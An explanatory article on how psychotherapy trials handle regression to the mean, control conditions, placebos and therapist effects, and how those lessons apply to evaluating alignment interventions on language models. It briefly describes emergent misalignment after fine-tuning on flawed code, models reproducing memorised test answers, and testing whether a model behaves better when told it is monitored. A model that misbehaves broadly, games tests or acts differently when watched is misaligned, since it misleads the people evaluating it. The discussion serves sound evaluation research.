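# How psychotherapies are tested, and what alignment evaluation can learn from it

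## What therapy trials and alignment tests try to show

Psychotherapy is treatment through conversation and guided practice, in which a trained therapist tries to change how someone who wants help with a psychological problem feels, thinks or acts. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. The two activities have almost nothing in common except a shared problem. When a patient recovers or a model behaves better, the psychologist or engineer can't tell from the improvement alone what caused it. Clinical psychologists have argued about how to find the cause since the 1950s, and many of their present methods grew out of that argument.

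### Why patients improve anyway

Suppose a woman with depression sees a therapist for four months and feels much better at the end. The therapy may have helped, but she might also have recovered without it. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety*, a 2023 review, estimates that 54% of young people with such symptoms recover within a year without any specific treatment. Something else may also have helped her, since someone who books a therapist may well tell a friend or take sick leave in the same month. *Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* describes 26 ways a treatment can look effective when it is not.

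Regression to the mean is a less obvious trap, because it can lower a group's average score even when no patient has changed. Any questionnaire score is partly noise. If a clinic admits everyone who scores above 20 on a depression scale, it will admit some people who usually score 18 but scored 22 that day, and turn away some who usually score 22 but scored 18. The admitted group's average is therefore higher than the average of their usual scores. At the second measurement nobody is excluded for a low score, so the random errors even out and the average falls.

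Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not just spontaneous remission*, measured how much patients improve before therapy starts. They studied 8,744 patients at an internet clinic in Stockholm, who filled in questionnaires when they signed up and again when they first logged in for treatment, typically about seven weeks later. Depression scores fell from 25.5 to 23.1 on a scale that runs to 54, and insomnia scores from 21.0 to 18.5 on a scale that runs to 28. On one of two social anxiety questionnaires, scores got very slightly worse. Patients who waited longer improved only slightly more. Waiting time accounted for about 19% of the drop in depression scores and 8% of the drop in insomnia scores, so most of the improvement came from something quicker than a gradual return to normal after signing up at a low point. Perhaps it was noise in the first score, relief at having seen a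 clinician, or a tendency to describe one's troubles more strongly when asking for help, but Huhn and colleagues could not separate these. Judging a therapy by before-and-after scores credits it with all of this improvement, whatever the cause.

### Eysenck's challenge and the randomized trial

Eysenck (1952), a psychologist at the Maudsley Hospital in London, turned this worry into an attack on the whole profession in *The Effects of Psychotherapy*. He pooled 19 published studies of more than 7,000 patients with neurosis, then a loose term for nervous disorders short of psychosis. He compared them with two groups from older records who had received little or no psychotherapy. One group was neurotic patients in American state hospitals, who got mostly custodial care. The other was 500 people who had claimed disability payments from an insurance company and had seen only their family doctors.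 In both groups 72% recovered or improved, in the insurance group within two years, compared with 44% of patients in psychoanalysis and 64% of patients whose therapists mixed several methods. Eysenck wrote that recovery rates fell as the amount of psychotherapy rose.

The comparison was poor, as Eysenck partly admitted. The groups differed in wealth and probably in how ill they were, different doctors had judged them, and the state hospitals probably had a looser standard for improvement. The family doctors had also given their patients sedatives and reassurance, so those patients were not entirely untreated. Eysenck counted patients who quit psychoanalysis as failures, which lowered its improvement rate by 22 points from the roughly 66% found among those who finished. He conceded that his figures did not disprove the value of therapy and called for properly planned experiments.

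Eysenck got the controlled studies he wanted. Wampold (2013), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, credits the quarrel with pushing researchers to run them, even though Eysenck was defending behaviour therapy, a rival to the treatments he attacked. By the mid-1970s there were hundreds of such studies.

The randomized controlled trial answers the challenge best. Researchers randomly assign patients from one pool to the groups they will compare, called arms. One arm gets the therapy, and another gets a control condition, which may be a place on a waiting list or some other treatment. The choice of control condition affects the result a good deal. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1980), in *Methods for Assessing the Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, explained the logic as a subtraction. Scores in the therapy arm combine the effect of the therapy, the effect of everything else in the patients'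 lives, and measurement error. Scores in the control arm contain only the last two, so the difference between the arms estimates the effect of the therapy. Random assignment makes the subtraction fair because, on average, it evens out all the patients' traits, including those that researchers didn't think to record and so couldn't match by hand. In any one small trial, the arms may still differ by luck.

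### Effect size and meta-analysis

Trials use different questionnaires, so a four-point gain in one cannot stand beside a nine-point gain in another. The effect size *d* gets round this by expressing the gap between two arms in standard deviations, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*d* = (mean of the therapy arm − mean of the control arm) ÷ standard deviation

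Suppose depression scores at the end of a trial average 16 in the therapy arm and 20 in the control arm, with a standard deviation of 8 in both. Lower scores are better, so the 4-point difference favours therapy, with *d* = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient is doing better than about 69% of the control patients.

That is close to the real figure for depression. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (2026) puts the average advantage of therapy over usual treatment in Western countries at 0.5 standard deviations, with 95% of effects between 0.25 and 0.75. On the same scale, the Stockholm patients improved by 0.38 for depression and 0.58 for insomnia during their wait. A study with no control group that used sign-up scores as its baseline would have counted this improvement as a benefit of therapy, even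 though it came before therapy began.

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies statistically, usually by averaging their effect sizes. Glass (1976) introduced the word in *Primary, secondary and meta-analysis of research*, and psychotherapy was the first large test of the method. Glass (2023) recalled that he read the 1952 paper twenty years after it appeared, found it "incompetent", and set out with Mary Lee Smith to redo the review. Earlier reviewers had counted how many studies came out significantly for or against therapy, which ignores the size of the effect and favours large studies. Smith and Glass (1977), in *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*, instead computed 833 effect sizes from 375 studies, with roughly 25,000 people in the therapy groups and as many in the comparison groups. They divided the difference between the group means by the control group's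 standard deviation, which is one of several conventions. The average effect size was 0.68, which puts the typical treated client ahead of 75% of untreated people. Only 12% of the effect sizes were negative, compared with the half or so expected if therapy did nothing and the studies had no flaws.

That average combines different kinds of outcome. Effects on fear and anxiety were about one standard deviation, effects on general adjustment about 0.6, and effects on work and school achievement smaller still. Smith and Glass also deliberately included weak studies to see whether rigour affected the results. Critics objected to much of this, but Wampold reports that several who redid the analysis reached the same result. The finding that caused most offence was that the various schools of therapy hardly differed in their effects, a claim that became known as the dodo bird verdict. In *This Week's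 Citation Classic* (1983), Smith and Glass admitted that they had perhaps been naive to think that numbers would settle the controversy. There is now little doubt that therapy works in general, but how well it works is still uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychotherapy* (2026) gives estimates from 0.20 or 0.30 up to 0.70, depending partly on how much bias one thinks remains in the trials.

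### What an alignment intervention changes

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, helpful or harmful. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. They may show it examples of the answers they want. They may also give the model's own answers scores, called rewards, and train it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

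A simpler way to change what a model does is to leave its weights alone and change the text it is given, for instance by adding a standing instruction to be honest. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) separate the two cases by starting a new conversation with nothing carried over. A change that came from the text disappears, while a change in the weights remains. Both count as alignment interventions, a term for anything done to a model to make its behaviour safer or closer to what its developers intend. But only a change that remains in the new conversation can support a claim that the intervention changed the model itself.

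An alignment evaluation is a set of test situations with a scoring rule, used to measure how often a model behaves as intended. A developer who wants a model to stop agreeing with users who are wrong might write 500 messages in which a user states something false, and score each reply by whether it corrects the error. If the model corrects 40% of the errors before fine-tuning and 70% after, this before-and-after result has the same weaknesses as one from a clinic.

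She would also do well to test more than the behaviour she trained. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on flawed computer code and found that the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which a test of their code alone would have missed. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

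### How models differ from patients

A developer can copy a model, apply the alignment intervention to one copy, and leave the other unchanged. The two arms of the test then start out exactly equal, whereas randomly assigning patients makes the arms of a therapy trial equal only on average. Schulz and Scheuber liken the untouched copy to a patient's earlier self, kept available for another examination. Because a model generates each word partly at random, identical copies can answer the same question differently, so a fair comparison requires repeated runs of each. Evaluators also cannot count a thousand answers from one model as a thousand patients.

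The developer can also use saved weights to restore the original model exactly, then try a different intervention or repeat the same test without the model remembering the first one. Patients do remember earlier tests, and merely rating their bad moods several times can make later ratings milder. Huhn and colleagues list this effect among the possible reasons for improvement before treatment.

A model's weights stay fixed until somebody trains it again, so natural recovery, which was central to Eysenck's case, cannot explain a model's improvement. Help from elsewhere still can, because a company can change the instructions or filters around a commercial model while an outside tester thinks that only the training has changed. Regression to the mean also affects models much as it affects patients. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer one time in five to each of a thousand questions. An engineer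 runs each question once, keeps the 200 or so that got harmful answers, fine-tunes the model and runs those 200 again. About 160 will now get harmless answers even if the fine-tuning did nothing. Running the same 200 questions through a copy of the model that was not fine-tuned would reveal this.

A more serious hazard for alignment tests is that the model may have been trained on the test. Published questionnaires appear in training data, sometimes with the expected answers, and a model can reproduce those answers without behaving differently elsewhere. Fine-tuning on material that closely resembles the evaluation causes the same problem. For published tests, Schulz and Scheuber suggest paraphrasing the items or writing new ones and checking whether the result holds.

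Findings about models also go out of date quickly. A therapist can still learn from how anxious people responded to treatment in 1977, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. The article by Schulz and Scheuber, from November 2026, uses both GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra, models from the same company that are two generations apart. The insurance claimants in Eysenck's comparison had at least five years of follow-up, and few models will stay in service that long. A trial on one model is therefore useful mainly if the intervention has the same effect on its successors, and somebody has to check that for each new model.

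### Psychiatric words and human processes

Researchers describe models in clinical language, as anxious, depressed, addicted or helpless. In 2026 Wekenborg and colleagues even proposed piloting psychological treatments on language models before trying them on people. Such language makes it easy to assume that something in the model works as it does in a patient, and Schulz and Scheuber set out what it would take to show that.

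Their main example is a 2025 experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard 20-item anxiety questionnaire. When given only the questionnaire, GPT-4 scored in the range of little or no anxiety. After a story about a traumatic event, such as a car crash or a military ambush, its scores rose into the high range, and a relaxation text then brought them part of the way down. GPT-4 could produce this pattern, which resembles a patient calming down, by continuing the story the way such writing usually goes, because it learned to predict text that includes psychology textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts of trauma. To test this, Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other companies to forecast how a person would score after reading each text. All three predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall. A model that really had an anxious state would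 give the same answers, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 had one or was only producing a plausible continuation of a text about anxiety.

Schulz and Scheuber break the claim that a model shares a process with people into three parts, each with a standard of evidence from psychiatry or a neighbouring field. First, the model's history must have caused the change, which a comparison with an identical copy without that history can show. Second, a process shared with people must be the only explanation for the change. Third, the change must fit one theory of the human process better than rival theories.

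Learned helplessness shows why the last demand matters. Dogs that had received shocks they could not stop later failed to escape shocks they could have stopped, and for decades psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. A rival theory held that animals are passive by default under prolonged shock and have to learn that they have control. Both theories predict the same behaviour, so watching the animals had not shown which process was at work. Amat and colleagues distinguished the theories by silencing a region at the front of the brain in rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel. The next day those rats were as passive as rats that had never had any control, as the rival theory predicts.

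When Schulz and Scheuber applied the three standards to 43 published studies of AI systems, 11 fully met the standard on causation and 25 partly met it. None of the studies of models trained on text ruled out that the model was extrapolating from that text. Three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, but none was conclusive. Two language models coded the studies, with no human check, and agreed less on the alternative explanations than on each study's basic design, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. The absence of any test for extrapolation is harder to attribute to coding errors.

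Eleven of the 43 studies came from AI safety research. Schulz and Scheuber do not fault these for leaving the human comparison untested, because the studies test whether a model is safe, not whether it works like a person. An engineer can compare a treated copy of a model with an untreated one and compute an effect size without assuming that either copy has moods. But a finding about patients, such as that a trusting relationship with a therapist helps them recover, gives no reason to expect the same of a language model.

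## Choosing what to compare the intervention with

Psychotherapy researchers mostly use one of five control conditions: no treatment, a waiting list, usual care, a psychological placebo or another credible therapy. Conditions later in this list generally give control patients more of what the therapy patients receive, which leaves fewer possible explanations for any difference in outcomes between the two groups.

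### No treatment and waiting lists

Patients in a no-treatment arm fill in the same questionnaires as everyone else, but get no therapy during the trial and expect none afterwards. Patients on a waiting list also get no therapy during the trial, but the researchers promise it to them afterwards. If the treated patients do better than either group, natural recovery and regression to the mean can't be the reason, and something about being in therapy probably helped. That could be the therapist's techniques, an hour a week with a sympathetic listener, or the hope that comes with starting treatment.

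Waiting lists are popular because everyone eventually gets treatment. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* points out that they can also resemble ordinary practice, since British patients with persistent pain often wait a long time for National Health Service treatment. But the promise of treatment may change what patients do while they wait. Someone who expects to start therapy in three months has less reason to look for help elsewhere or try to change anything on their own.

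*Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014) looked for this effect in 49 trials of cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT) for depression, with 2,730 participants. CBT works on the connections between a patient's thoughts, behaviour and feelings. The paper used network meta-analysis, which links trials through the arms they share. If CBT beats a waiting list by a wide margin in some trials and beats no treatment by a narrow margin in others, then no treatment probably beats a waiting list.

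The results are odds ratios. The odds of responding to treatment are the number of patients who respond divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one arm by the odds in another. The Mental Elf's *It's all in the control group*, a blog post about the study, gives CBT's odds ratios as 6.26 against a waiting list, 2.36 against no treatment and 1.65 against a psychological placebo. If half of the CBT patients responded, these ratios would correspond to response rates of about 14% on a waiting list, 30% with no treatment and 38% with the placebo. The interval around the last ratio ran from 0.76 to 3.13. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so these trials could not show that CBT works better than a placebo.

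The odds of responding were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list. Furukawa and colleagues therefore suggested that a waiting list may be a nocebo, a supposedly inactive condition that leaves people worse off. The evidence was weak, because only a quarter of the trials had a low risk of bias and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing trials to stay unpublished.

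A larger analysis, *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021), covered 123 trials and 12,596 people. People on waiting lists were again the least likely to respond. Compared with a waiting list, the odds of responding were 1.93 times as high with no treatment, 2.03 times as high with a psychological placebo and 2.66 times as high with a placebo pill. Waiting lists seem to inflate therapy's measured effect because patients on them improve less than patients in usual care, while therapy patients improve about as much in both kinds of trial. *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, which tested the design itself, urges caution about making people wait when they are ready to change, though none of this proves that waiting does lasting harm.

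### Usual care

Patients in a usual-care arm get whatever treatment their community or health system already offers. A therapy that beats usual care would probably improve on what patients now get, which is what a health service wants to know. The result doesn't show why the therapy did better, and "usual care" can mean anything from good specialist treatment to nothing.

Munder, Geisshüsler and colleagues (2022), in *Intensity of Treatment as Usual and Its Impact*, checked the control arms of 89 depression trials for six features, such as whether every patient received some treatment for depression and whether mental health professionals provided it. Usual-care arms had one of the six on average. Therapy's advantage was 0.32 standard deviations over usual-care arms with at least one feature and 0.63 over those with none, which is close to the 0.68 found in trials with waiting lists. Munder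 and colleagues counted a feature as absent if the trial report didn't mention it, so some arms recorded as having none may have had one or more. Five reports described the same control group as both usual care and a waiting list.

It is also risky to compare a therapy's effects on different disorders when the trials use different controls. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 375 trials of CBT. Effect sizes were above 0.94 in trials with waiting lists and ranged from 0.22 to 1.13 in trials with usual care. Researchers used waiting lists mostly for anxiety disorders, eating disorders, post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so part of CBT's apparent success with those conditions may come from the weak control.

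Comparing therapy with medication has the same problem. *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments?* collected trials of treatments for depressed young people. Every drug trial used a placebo pill as its control, while the 62 control arms in the therapy trials included 14 waiting lists and 28 usual-care arms. A bigger effect for therapy in these data would therefore not show that therapy works better than drugs.

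### Placebo therapy

In a drug trial, the placebo is a pill that looks and tastes like the drug but lacks its active chemical. If neither patients nor doctors can tell who has which, patients in both groups have the same hopes, and any difference between the groups is due to the chemical. A psychological placebo is meant to isolate a therapy's specific ingredient in the same way, by leaving out only the component that, according to the therapy's own theory, produces the change. Patients still get the same number of sessions, of the same length, with an equally qualified therapist who presents the sessions as a possible treatment. Beating a good placebo is therefore evidence that the specific ingredient works, whereas beating a waiting list is only evidence that the therapy works as a whole.

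Good placebos for psychotherapy are hard to build. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* (Locher, Gaab and Blease, 2018) explains that researchers have to design each one specially. A placebo must keep the common factors, which are features that many therapies share, such as an empathetic therapist, a believable explanation and the expectation of improvement. But removing the specific ingredient tends to remove some of these too. *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale* (Gaab, Kossowsky and colleagues, 2019) cites a trial of CBT for depressed elderly patients in which the control therapists talked about hobbies, sport and current affairs and mostly avoided emotional matters. Depressed patients might well not see how such conversations were meant to help them.

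Researchers can make a placebo more believable by having patients talk about what troubles them while the therapist listens warmly, but this is already a treatment, known as nondirective supportive therapy. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, note that trials often use it as a comparison without specific ingredients. They add that it can relieve depression by itself, though often by less than other therapies do. Researchers therefore have to choose between a placebo that patients may not believe in and one that may relieve their depression.

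Gaab and colleagues also tested how much a believable explanation and a friendly manner can help without a real treatment. In three experiments, 421 healthy students watched silent videos of moving green shapes. Some learned that they were in the control group. Others heard an invented psychological explanation of why the videos would help them, from an experimenter who was either warm or coolly technical. In the largest experiment, with 258 people, those who got both the explanation and the warmth reported 0.40 standard deviations less stress a week after their second session. Stress did not fall in the groups that got only one of the two, or neither. In the first experiment, though, the explanation alone made people calmer. Results from healthy students rating their own stress may not carry over to patients with a disorder, but a placebo therapist who seems unconvinced could plausibly lose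 an effect of this size, and researchers would then attribute the difference to the treatment's specific ingredient.

Psychotherapy is also harder to blind than a drug, because patients know what their sessions are about and therapists have to know which treatment to deliver. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* (Enck and Zipfel, 2019) describes how patients who realize they are in the control arm may be disappointed, drop out or feel worse. All three make the therapy look better. Enck and Zipfel suspect that the lack of blinding matters less for therapy than it would for drugs, because a meta-analysis found slightly larger effects in blinded drug trials than in unblinded therapy trials for depression. That is weak evidence, since the two sets of trials differed in much besides blinding. Researchers can still have patients rated by someone who doesn't know which treatment they received.

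The choice of comparison matters because the specific ingredient may account for little of the improvement. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites an estimate that spontaneous recovery accounts for nearly a third of the improvement in depression and nonspecific factors for nearly half, which leaves about a fifth for the specific ingredient. Even so, *Cognitive behavioural therapy compared to control conditions in treating bulimia nervosa*, a 2026 review, found no trial that had compared CBT for bulimia or binge eating with a psychological placebo.

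### Another credible therapy

Researchers can avoid designing a placebo by comparing the new therapy with an established one. Both groups of patients then get a real treatment from therapists who believe in it, and a difference shows that one treatment suits these patients better. But *Placebo Groups in Research on the Effectiveness of ABA Therapeutic Techniques* points out that a new therapy that does worse may be either less effective or not effective at all. A tie is informative only if the established therapy worked in this trial, which a two-arm comparison can't confirm.

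High recovery rates in both arms don't show that either treatment works, because patients who know they are getting a real treatment expect more from it. Enck and Zipfel cite a finding that the response to antidepressants was 1.79 times as high in trials where everyone got an active drug as in trials where some got a placebo. A third arm with a placebo or no treatment would help, but the trial would need more patients.

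### The same choices for a model

Developers of AI models face similar choices, and most are easier to carry out. Suppose the developer who wants a model to correct users' errors fine-tunes it, and it then corrects 70% of them. The table gives invented results for four models she might compare it with.

| Comparison model | Nearest control in a therapy trial | Errors corrected | Lead of the new method |
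|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched copy | No treatment | 40% | 30 points |
| Same amount of ordinary training | Usual care | 50% | 20 points |
| Training on irrelevant data of the same form | Psychological placebo | 58% | 12 points |
| Rival method, tuned with equal effort | Another credible therapy | 68% | 2 points |

Waiting lists have no counterpart here, because an untouched copy that the developer plans to train next month behaves the same as one she will leave alone. If the 30-point lead over the untouched copy is too large to be due to chance, the fine-tuning caused it. But the corrected errors in her examples may not have produced the lead. Fine-tuning might have made the model's answers longer, for instance, which leaves more room for a correction.

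For the second comparison, she gives another copy the same amount of training on the data she would otherwise have used. She can match the two by the number of examples or, as OpenAI did for one baseline in a trial it published in 2026, by the amount of computation. The 20-point lead measures the benefit of training on the new data instead of the ordinary data. Like usual care, ordinary training can include a lot that helps or almost nothing, so she needs to report what it contained.

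The third model's data matches hers in the number, length and tone of conversations, but leaves out the content that is supposed to matter. When Betley and colleagues studied the effects of training on flawed code, they fine-tuned other copies of the model on sound code, and those copies did not misbehave in ordinary conversation. This suggested that the flaws, rather than training on code in general, caused the misbehavior in the copies trained on flawed code.

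For the irrelevant data, our developer might use conversations in which everything the user says is true, so that the model never sees a correction. But a model trained on users who are always right may learn to agree with them, and the control would then make the model worse, as a waiting list may make patients worse. Conversations about recipes would avoid that problem but look less like the real data. Her task is still easier than the therapist's, because she can change one feature of the data and keep the rest, and she has no disappointment to control for. The people who score the model's answers may still know which copy is which, so they need to be blinded as much as the raters in a therapy trial do.

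A comparison with a rival method is fair only if the developer tunes both with equal care. Training methods have settings, such as how strongly each example changes the weights, and a poor setting can make a good method look useless. If she tries forty settings for her own method and one for the rival, any difference in results partly reflects the extra tuning. In the invented table both methods had equal attempts, and a lead of 2 points on 500 test messages could easily be luck. She would have good grounds for saying that her method works, but almost none for saying that it works better than what already exists.

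She can run all four comparisons because they require only computation and staff time and leave no patient untreated. The comparison with the untouched copy takes the fewest resources and belongs in every test. The others matter once she makes a claim about why the method works or whether anyone should switch to it.

### A placebo for edited prompts

Many tests of models change the prompt, the text a model is given, but not the weights. An evaluator might tell a model that somebody is monitoring the conversation and see whether it behaves better, or change the patient's gender in a medical question and see whether the model's advice changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why the evaluator needs a control before attributing a difference in the answers to the monitoring or the gender.

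Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, a language model, 919 patient descriptions from a set of medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed the answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without this comparison, the first result would look like a serious bias. An edit that changes a prompt's meaning also changes its wording, and the wording alone may change the model's answer. The paraphrase acts as a placebo because it changes the wording but not the patient's gender.

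The size of the edit matters too. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of a prompt's tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) that they paraphrased from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers on one question rose from 6% to 14%. A gender edit could therefore look harmless or alarming just because it changed less or more of the prompt than the paraphrase did. To match the two, the researchers measured the fraction of tokens the gender edit changed in each prompt and asked a language model for a paraphrase that changed the same fraction, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, they used the closest paraphrase that changed fewer tokens than the target.

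Counting changed answers is a crude measure. If a model's probability of answering "yes" drops from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same although something has shifted. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities directly, using measures of the distance between two sets of probabilities. One of these, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets are identical and can't exceed 1. For each prompt *i* they computed

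Δ*ᵢ* = (distance between the original and the gender-edited prompt's probabilities) − (distance between the original and the paraphrased prompt's probabilities)

and used a paired *t*-test to check whether the average Δ was above zero by more than chance would explain. Each prompt serves as its own control in this test, so differences between easy and hard cases drop out. For the share of changed answers, which is a single number for the whole set, they redrew the prompts at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and counted how often the gender edit failed to change more answers than the paraphrase.

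Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, which had reported that edits to gender and writing style affected models more than they affected human experts. The reanalysis used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care and two models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. Two of the edits swapped or removed gender, and two made the writing more hesitant or more colourful. With five measures, there were 120 tests. Some of these would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so each test needed a p-value below about 0.004. Only 5 met that threshold, all for colourful language on the smaller model, so the reanalysis found no significant effect of the gender edits.

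A weaker control, such as the random variation in a model's answers to an unchanged prompt, would have led to a different conclusion. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than this variation. Twelve of those 14 effects disappeared when the edits were compared with the paraphrase, much as a therapy's advantage over a waiting list can disappear when it is compared with a placebo.

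Yang and colleagues checked whether the paraphrase test was too strict to detect a real effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking the models whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, far more often than with paraphrasing. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had at most a borderline effect on the smaller model.

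The test also detected a real bias. The model Qwen3-32B read professional biographies and classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. This bias was clear in the probabilities, but it seldom changed the answer, because the model usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other. The gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did.

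The negative results are less conclusive than the positive one. With only 100 patient descriptions and a strict threshold, the reanalysis could easily have missed a modest gender effect. Some paraphrases may also have slightly changed a patient's story, which would make the baseline too high and the test too hard to pass. Yang and colleagues accept both points and take a failed test to mean "no different from paraphrasing", which is a weaker claim than "no effect".

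Comparing only the amount of change can also miss bias. Suppose paraphrases change 14% of a model's answers in no particular direction, while making the patient a woman changes 14%, nearly always towards less treatment. The two rates would match, but women would still get worse advice. For the biographies, Yang and colleagues also estimated the direction of the shift, and an evaluator looking for bias against a particular group should do the same.

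## Counting independent cases

Even with a fair comparison, researchers have to decide whether the difference between a trial's arms is too large to be due to chance. The usual statistical tests assume that cases are independent, meaning that one patient's result doesn't help predict another's in the same arm. Patients who share a therapist usually violate this assumption, and so do answers from the same trained model.

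### Patients who share a therapist

*A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1974 study in which Ricks compared two therapists who had treated emotionally disturbed adolescents. Four of one therapist's 15 patients developed schizophrenia as adults, compared with 11 of the other's 13. The adolescents called the first therapist "supershrink", while the second had become depressed and had little energy for the most disturbed patients. The two groups of patients may have differed from the start. But if the therapists caused the gap, and they had been delivering different treatments in a trial, the first therapist's skill would have looked like an effect of the treatment.

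Some real trials had this design. *Implications of Therapist Effects for the Design and Analysis of Comparative Studies* (Crits-Christoph and Mintz, 1991) examined 140 comparisons of psychological treatments that a leading journal published between 1980 and early 1990. In 26 of them, one therapist or pair of therapists treated everyone, or each treatment had only one therapist, so nobody could separate the treatment's effect from the therapist's.

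Using several therapists per treatment helps, but each therapist's patients still tend to do better or worse together. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly:

ρ = (variance between therapists) ÷ (variance between therapists + variance among patients of the same therapist)

ρ is 0 if all therapists get the same results on average and 1 if everyone who sees a given therapist has the same outcome. In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, the variance in improvement was 2.117 between therapists and 34.641 between patients, so ρ = 2.117 ÷ 36.758, or 0.058. Therapists can differ meaningfully even when ρ is this small. The average patient improved by 7.8 points, and the standard deviation between therapists was about 1.5 points (the square root of 2.117). Patients of a therapist one standard deviation above average would improve by about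 9.3 points, and patients of one equally far below by about 6.4.

Most estimates are about this size. Baldwin and Imel's 2013 review found an average of 5% across 46 studies, about 3% in trials and 7% in ordinary practice. A lower figure in trials makes sense, because researchers train and supervise trial therapists to work alike. Johns and colleagues updated the review with 20 newer studies, which also averaged 5%, but with 8.2% in trials and 5% in practice. Only three of the 20 were trials, and their figures ranged from 1% to 29%, so the reversal may well be due to chance. Petter, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites*, estimated 1.1% in a German trial with 79 therapists, but even with that many therapists, the interval ran from 0 to 8.1%.

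How much results vary between therapists also seems to depend on the type of therapy. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* reports that, in a depression trial, therapists accounted for 16% of the variance in clinicians' ratings when they gave psychodynamic therapy, which explores patients' feelings and relationships fairly freely, but only 2% when they gave CBT, which follows a more fixed plan.

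### The design effect

Take *m* patients of one therapist, whose scores each have variance σ² and correlate with one another at ρ. If the patients were independent, the variance of their average would be σ² ÷ *m*. Because they aren't, it is

(σ² ÷ *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* describes it as the number by which researchers must multiply the sample size they would otherwise need. Dividing the actual number of patients by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent patients. With 20 patients per therapist and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so 200 patients are equivalent to about 103 independent ones.

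A researcher who analyses them as 200 independent cases will too often find effects that aren't there. Kahan and Morris (2013), in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials*, simulated trials of a treatment that did nothing, with 10 or 50 therapists who each saw 10 or 20 patients on average. At the usual threshold, 5% of such trials should give a false positive. When each therapist worked in only one arm and the analysis ignored therapists, the rate was 13.6% with ρ = 0.05 and 21.5% with ρ = 0.10. Averaging each therapist's patients and comparing the therapists' averages returned the rate to about 5%. So did having every therapist split their patients equally between the arms, because a gifted therapist then raises both averages.

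Crits-Christoph and Mintz had found higher rates of false effects when they simulated more severe conditions. With 8 patients per therapist and 15% of the variance between therapists, 23% of simulated trials reported a false effect. That rose to 52% with 15 patients per therapist and 25% of the variance between therapists. Of the 114 published studies with more than one therapist, 77 ignored differences between therapists. Another 32 first tested for them at the ordinary 5% threshold, but a small trial can easily miss differences large enough to distort its main result. Only four studies accounted for therapist differences adequately.

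### One training run is one case

A training run carries out a training procedure once, from start to finish, and produces one model. Many details of a run are random, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and changing it produces another model that has had the same training but behaves somewhat differently. All the answers from one model are affected by the same random choices, just as all the patients of one therapist are affected by the same therapist.

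Whether this matters depends on what the developer is claiming. If she only wants to know, before releasing this model, how often it corrects users' errors, then each of a thousand answers is a useful observation. If she wants to say that her training method makes models correct more errors, her claim is about the models that she or someone else might train with it, and she has tested only one. Crits-Christoph and Mintz make the same distinction for therapists. If the analysis of a trial doesn't allow for differences between therapists, its result applies only to those who took part.

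Suppose she trains three models per arm and collects 1,000 answers from each, and suppose ρ is 0.05, as it often is for therapists. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95. Her 3,000 answers in each arm are worth 3,000 ÷ 50.95, or about 59 independent ones. Collecting more answers barely helps:

| Training runs per arm | Answers per run | Design effect | Independent answers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
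| 3 | 100 | 5.95 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 59 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 500.95 | just under 60 |
| 10 | 300 | 15.95 | 188 |
| 30 | 100 | 5.95 | 504 |

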